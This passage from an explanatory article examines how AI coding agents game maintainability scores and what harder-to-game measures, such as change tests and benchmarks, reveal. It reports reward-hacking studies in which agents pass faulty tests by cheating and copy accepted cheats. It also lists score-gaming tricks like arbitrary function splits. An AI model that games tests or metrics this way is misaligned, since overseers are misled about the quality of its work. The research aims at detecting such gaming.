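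A popular model's habits can appear in thousands of projects without anyone copying them, whereas one developer's habits affect only a few. This changes the reference code used to calculate a percentile score. A C function with an MI of 60 scores higher than about 75% of the human-written functions that Improta and colleagues collected, but only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder's versions of them. If DeepSeek-Coder had written a quarter of the reference code, the function would score higher than 61% of it, and if the model had written half, the function would fall below the median.

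A developer would then have to write shorter functions just to keep the same rank, even if the longer ones needed the extra lines to handle errors. Improta and colleagues add that model-written code becomes training data for later models, which could pass on the same habits. So far, though, Marchezan and colleagues have found no consistent rise in code similarity across projects.

Agents can also copy each other directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its program passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that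 the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file containing their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

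Vaid compares this with research on social norms, in which people break rules more readily after seeing signs that others have. But the experiments included no people, so we have no human figure to compare with the 94%. Gaming probably also spreads differently among developers and agents. A developer has to hear about a trick, understand it and risk a colleague's disapproval, while an agent may read the trick as part of its task and can use it minutes later.

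Agents may also lose the habit more easily than developers, because a company can start a new conversation but can't make a developer forget a trick. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

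In a shared codebase, a badly split function that passes a merge gate becomes an accepted example for every agent that reads it later. Vaid's figures probably overstate how often agents would copy it, because no program could pass the faulty test without cheating, whereas code can usually pass a maintainability gate without it. But the figures could also understate copying, because Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade the cheats, and few projects forbid developers to split a function in the wrong place.

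Models differ a lot in how often they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a project and ran Anthropic's agent Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the hack, but none removed it, so the next agent could still read it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found in an experiment that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

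### One trick in every language

Developers usually know a few languages well, which limits how they can game a score. Someone who writes mostly Python may know that `_ = limit` can silence a warning about an unused parameter, but not that `(void)limit;` can do the same in C. Neither line does anything useful in the program. Both idioms are common in public code, so a model has probably seen them many times and can use whichever one the analyser accepts.

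The models that Improta and colleagues studied wrote short functions in Python, Java and C, which shows that one habit can raise scores in several languages, although these models weren't gaming the scores. A company that finds this habit in a model's Python code has good reason to check its Java and C code too.

Models also make it easier to game a score by translating code into another language. A model can translate a 40-line function in about a minute. A team that would never have rewritten its C program by hand to gain a few points of MI might now do it with a model in an afternoon.

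A model that can raise scores in several languages may not keep programs working equally well in all of them. With feedback, Hagatulah and colleagues' agent raised the scores of most programs in all three languages, but its C++ and Java programs failed their tests more often than its Python programs did. A developer who doesn't know the new language may be unable to tell whether a translation is correct, and may have to rely on the tests and the score.

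### Why models can be easier to correct

A company can give the same model the same task hundreds of times, showing it the score in some runs and hiding it in others. It can't do this with a developer, who will remember the first attempt. Suppose a model games the score in 5% of runs when the score is hidden. By a standard calculation, about 430 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% when the score is shown. Few companies employ enough developers for a comparable test.

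Repeated testing works less well if the model recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and users as a test, and wrote the code that users preferred. The model might have chosen differently in ordinary work.

Companies can also change a model's instructions and measure the effect the same day. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working in teams, 4 of 68 cheated when the instructions omitted that sentence and they had no earlier code to read. Telling an agent that a change will be merged if it raises CodeHealth might have a similar effect, so a company could test its agents with and without that sentence before adopting it.

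Warnings can also reduce cheating. When one agent warned its team about the faulty test, cheats fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. But when the team's file had already marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

If new instructions don't work, the model's developers can retrain it, which changes its behaviour in every project that adopts the new version. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

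All ten problems already had public benchmarks that the agents could use to measure progress. There doesn't seem to be a benchmark for gaming a maintainability score, so a team would first need a reliable way to recognise gaming. Otherwise, retraining could have the same result as Kadam's training, which reduced analyser findings but hardly changed how people rated the code.

Models are also useful for work that developers keep putting off. Developers usually have something more urgent to do than rename 300 variables in a program that already works. Improta and colleagues cite a study which found that developers never fixed a substantial share of the problems introduced by AI-written changes to real projects. An agent can work through such a backlog overnight, but a person still has to find time to review the result.

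## Measures of maintainability that are harder to game

The most direct way to test whether code is easy to change is to have developers or models change it. Researchers can give them the same new requirement for two versions of a program, then compare how often the changed programs work and how long the changes took. Joining lines or adding functions that nothing calls raises the MI but doesn't make later changes easier, so neither edit would improve the results of such a test. The method takes more work than computing a score, and someone has to choose which changes to test.

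### New requirements for finished code

*MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaintainBench, a set of more than 500 Python problems made by changing the requirements of problems from five existing benchmarks. Each change adds a feature, alters the interface, switches to another data structure or requires error handling. GPT-4o drafted the new problems, solutions and tests, and experts corrected them.

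First, a model writes a program for the original problem. A fixed model, GPT-4o-mini, then changes that program to meet the new requirement, and tests check the result. The main score is the share of changes that GPT-4o-mini gets right within five attempts.

The table shows results on hard contest problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote every first version, either alone or in a pipeline where several copies of the model share the work. MaintainCoder is Wang and colleagues' own pipeline, which plans the program's structure before writing code.

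| First version by | MI | Cyclomatic complexity | Changes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 56.1 | 6.4 | 23.4% |
| AgentCoder | 60.9 | 8.3 | 18.0% |
| MapCoder | 63.6 | 8.2 | 15.6% |
| MaintainCoder | 60.5 | 2.7 | 27.3% |

MapCoder's programs had the best MI and were the hardest to change, although the gap to GPT-4o-mini alone is only about ten problems. They also had more branches than GPT-4o-mini's programs, and Wang and colleagues call the rise in both MI and branch count contradictory. The MI formula allows both to rise because 1.7 extra branches lower the raw score by only 0.4 points, and slightly shorter functions more than make up for that.

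The MI did much better when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the first versions. On another set of contest problems, ranking its six setups by MI gives the same order as ranking them by changes solved, with only the last two swapped. So the MI is not always wrong, but a team that computes only the MI can't tell whether it is wrong for their code.

The results probably overstate how much easier MaintainCoder's programs are to change. Its first versions solved 57% of the original hard contest problems, compared with 46% for GPT-4o-mini alone, and a maintainer has to repair a broken program as well as change it.

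### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build a program from scratch and then extend it several times. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps. The agent sees neither the tests nor the later requirements, and it starts each step with only the code from the previous one. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic into every function has a lot to rewrite.

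Hidden tests check each step, and two further scores describe the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of the complexity sits in complicated functions:

```
mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

A function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines has a mass of 12 × 6 = 72. If the program's other functions are all simple and their masses also add up to 72, its erosion is 0.5.

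None of the 15 models completed any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8% of the steps. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the model wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed wasteful habits to avoid. It lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code usually started out cleaner and then got worse at about the same rate as without the prompt. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish. A company that judges a prompt by the first version of the code would therefore overestimate its benefit.

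Erosion averaged 0.34 in 473 human-written Python projects, half the agents' 0.68, and rose over time in 53% of the projects. The comparison is rough because a human commit may change a few lines, while each benchmark step adds a whole feature. Kadam has since tested thirteen newer models on SlopCodeBench and other benchmarks, and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable code.

Erosion is easy to game. If the agent splits the function with a complexity of 12 into two functions with complexities of 7 and 6, erosion falls from 0.5 to 0, no matter where it makes the split. Erosion also predicts little about the next step. Its correlation was −0.02 with passing that step and 0.17 with the step's cost, compared with −0.21 and 0.50 for plain lines of code. The hidden tests at later steps are the part of SlopCodeBench that is hard to game.

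### Months of changes to real projects

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws its 100 tasks from 68 real Python projects. The published release used in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) has 226 tasks. Each task gives the agents an old version of a project and the tests from a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. An "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them, the tests run again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

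The score, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the progress after each round. If the old version passes 50 of the tests and the later one passes 100, an agent whose code passes 60, 75 and 90 after three rounds has closed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of the gap. Each round's weight is γ times the weight of the round before:

```
EvoScore = (γ × 0.2 + γ² × 0.5 + γ³ × 0.8) / (γ + γ² + γ³)
```

The score is 0.5 when γ is 1 and 0.63 when γ is 2. Later rounds count for more because poor early decisions should start to cause problems then.

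Most of the 20 models finished fewer than half of the tasks. Most also broke a previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

A high EvoScore may reflect programming skill more than maintainable code, because the same model writes the changes and later has to build on them. Orlanski and colleagues add that an agent working in a project designed by people never faces the consequences of its own early design decisions.

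Models scored higher than people on the MI in the single functions that Improta and colleagues collected, but SWE-CI found the opposite. On the tasks they solved, all 20 models did worse than the human developers on the MI, although 15 did better on Pylint's score. Chen and colleagues conclude that model code is tidy on the surface and complex underneath. A simpler explanation is that the models changed fewer lines than the developers did. If they added new logic to existing functions where a developer would have written new ones, the average function got longer and the MI fell. Models can thus score above or below people on the MI depending on whether they write new functions or edit old ones.

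### Swapping the author of the first version

SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI can't separate the quality of the code from the skill of the agent that changes it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates them by varying only who wrote the starting code. The researchers took 1,377 tasks from real projects in ten languages and emptied the functions that each task concerned. An agent rewrote those functions, and the researchers kept the versions that passed the existing tests but had not already solved the task. The same agent then tried to solve the task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the original human one.

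The agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% of tasks solved to 32.0%. Each model tried each version only once, so luck accounts for some of the differences.

Patel and colleagues then tested what predicted the outcome in 405 cases where the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. Differences between the first versions in lines of code, Halstead volume and cyclomatic complexity, the three inputs of the MI, did not predict which version led to success. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, for example by quietly returning nothing where the original stopped with an error. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version led to success by 1.83.

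Part of this effect may not reflect maintainability. The project's developers wrote the tests to fit their own code, so an agent's code can be easy to change and still fail a test because it reports an error in a different but sensible way. A model examined the failures and linked only about a fifth of them to the changed behaviour, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

### Developers who inherit code written with AI

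In these experiments an agent makes the later changes. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised experiment in which people made them. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 other participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Nearly all participants were professional developers.

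The second group showed no significant difference between the two kinds of code in completion time, CodeHealth, test coverage or how productive the developers felt.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the completion times are the participants' own estimates.

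The result is also weak evidence about gamed code. Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when developers mostly worked alongside an assistant instead of handing whole tasks to an agent, and nobody told them to raise a score. Repeating the experiment with a required CodeHealth score for half of the first group would show whether that requirement makes the next developer's work easier or harder.

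Maintainability can also be judged by tracking how code changes in real projects. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files written by agents and 508 written by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the people's files. People made 83% of all later changes to the agents' files. Sawada and colleagues warn that few changes don't necessarily mean good code, because developers may avoid a file they find hard to understand, or nobody may be using it. Scoring code by how rarely it changes would therefore reward unused code.

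### Cheaper checks

One run of SlopCodeBench with GPT-5.5 cost about $296, and experiments with developers cost far more. Most teams will rely on cheaper checks, each of which stops only some kinds of gaming.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Empty files, deleted features | Bad splits, untested error handling |
| Adjusting for size | Points for short code | Poor names, missing checks |
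| Comparing within one language | Switching languages, changing the mix | Any edit within a language |
| Several analysers | Directives and tricks aimed at one tool | Faults for which no tool has a rule |
| A held-out measure | Edits aimed at the known score | Tricks that happen to raise both |
| Developers reading a sample | Arbitrary splits, misleading comments | Rare tricks |
| A model as judge | Poor names, missing comments | Code that only looks well explained |

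Tests can give less protection when they are used to choose among many answers. Kadam used tests to rank answers in best-of-n sampling, and as the number of samples grew, the chosen programs from both Gemma models passed fewer of the hidden tests.

Adjusting for size helps more with counts of code smells than with the maintainability index (MI). A team can compare smell counts for programs of similar length that do the same job.

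Different analysers can also measure the same thing. The dataset that Coppola and colleagues plan to use had 349 measurements from static analysers, but 230 remained after they merged the duplicates. Two tools that agree may therefore be counting the same branches. It is more informative to use an analyser that has different rules and is kept out of the feedback loop. For example, CodeQL showed a third of the improvement that Bandit did.

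A sample for human review can be small. If 5% of changes game the score, a reviewer who reads 60 random changes has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 45%. The reviewer also has to recognise the gaming, which takes longer for a badly chosen split than for a directive.

Model judges are cheap enough to run on all of the code, and their ratings reflect things that the MI doesn't measure. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) had nine models rate 12 Java classes from 0 to 100. They removed the comments, replaced the names with obscure ones, or refactored the code to remove smells, and repeated each rating ten times. The edits changed the ratings from all nine models.

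This sensitivity is useful, because good names and comments do help maintainers. But a model could also raise its rating by adding confident comments and descriptive names to code that is otherwise no better. Simões and Venson didn't test false comments or compare the ratings with people's, so it is unclear how often a judge would notice. The ratings also varied between repeats for 9% to 15% of the evaluations. Kadam cites research showing that model judges favour longer answers, so Kadam's ratings included a correction for length. A team should therefore check a judge's ratings against those of its own developers, and should never train a model on the judge it uses for the final comparison.

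### How a change test can be gamed

Some measures of change have the same weaknesses as the older scores. Besides counting successful changes, Wang and colleagues report how many lines each change touched as a percentage of the original program. On one set of problems, changes to GPT-4o-mini's own programs touched 17 lines on average, or 140%. Changes to MaintainCoder's programs touched 19 lines but only 29%, so those programs must have been several times longer. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage because good refactoring can add lines, but adding useless lines would also lower it.

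A model can also prepare for the changes it expects. MaintainBench has only four kinds, and a model trained on it might learn to write functions like this:

```
def capped_sum(a, b, cap=10, floor=None, on_error=None):
```

If someone later needs a cap of 12, the `cap` parameter is good design. The other two options may never be useful, and every maintainer has to read and test them. Changes taken from a project's real history are harder to predict, although a model may have seen that history in training. In SWE-CI, the programmer agent may also read the tests, so it could write code that handles only the cases they check.

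The choice of maintainer also matters. Code in a model's own style may be easy for it to change but not for anyone else, and the model could leave comments that steer the next agent but don't help a person. Patel and colleagues left out people extending agents' code because that would have required recruiting many developers. Nobody seems to have measured how well an agent's success at changing code predicts a developer's.

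Change tests are also difficult to match across languages. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 sources on research software and concluded that quality metrics transfer "cleanly within a language and domain but poorly across them". Measuring changes directly doesn't remove the problem. Some MaintainBench changes require a program to handle Python's `ZeroDivisionError`. C has no such error to catch, so a C programmer would have to check the divisor beforehand, which is a different task. The maintainer may also be better at one language than another, so a low success rate in C may be due more to the maintainer's skill than to the code.

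The existing experiments don't help much in comparing languages. MaintainBench and SWE-CI cover only Python, and Borg and colleagues used only Java. Patel and colleagues covered ten languages, but with different projects and tasks in each. SlopCodeBench comes closest. Its problems specify only a program's external behavior, so the same tests could check a version in any language, but Orlanski and colleagues ran it only in Python because of the cost.

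### Comparing two models in three languages

A company that wants to know whether model A or model B writes more maintainable Python, Java and C could combine these methods as follows.

1. Write tasks that describe only a program's outside behaviour, so that the same tests work in all three languages. Write one later change for each task, avoid changes that depend on a feature of one language, and keep the changes and all tests secret.
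2. Have each model write every program twice in each language, once with a plain instruction and once with access to its MI and an instruction to raise it.
3. Run the tests and report how many programs pass. For the remaining steps, keep only the tasks where all four programs in that language work.
4. Give each program to the same maintainer, a model from a third company, without saying who wrote it. Let it attempt the change three times, and count the change as successful if at least two attempts pass.
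5. Compare A with B only within a language.
6. Have developers make some of the same changes, and check whether they struggle with the same programs as the maintainer model.

The number of tasks needed depends on how often the two models' programs lead to different results. If the maintainer succeeds only with A's program on 20% of tasks and only with B's on 10%, about 230 tasks per language give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That requires 2,760 programs and 8,280 attempted changes. At GPT-5.5's average of $1.51 per step in SlopCodeBench, the comparison would cost about $17,000 before paying any developers. A company might do this once before choosing a model and use the cheaper checks afterward.

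Here is an invented set of results:

| Language | MI, A / B | Successful changes, A / B | A's MI when shown the score | A's successful changes when shown the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 70 / 62 | 58% / 66% | 78 | 49% |
| Java | 67 / 61 | 61% / 62% | 73 | 70% |
| C | 68 / 54 | 41% / 55% | 69 | 41% |

Model A has the better MI in every language, but the maintainer does better with B's code in Python and C, and about equally well with both in Java, so A's higher MI does not mean its code is easier to maintain. The maintainer may be worse at C than at Python, so the fall from 58% with A's Python to 41% with A's C is not evidence that A writes worse C.

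When A sees its score, its Python gets a higher MI but becomes harder to change, so A is gaming the score there. In Java, both the MI and the success rate rise, which suggests that A improved the code. In C, both barely change. Averaged over the three languages, A's MI rises by five points and its success rate stays at 53%, so a company that looked only at the averages would miss both the gaming in Python and the improvement in Java.
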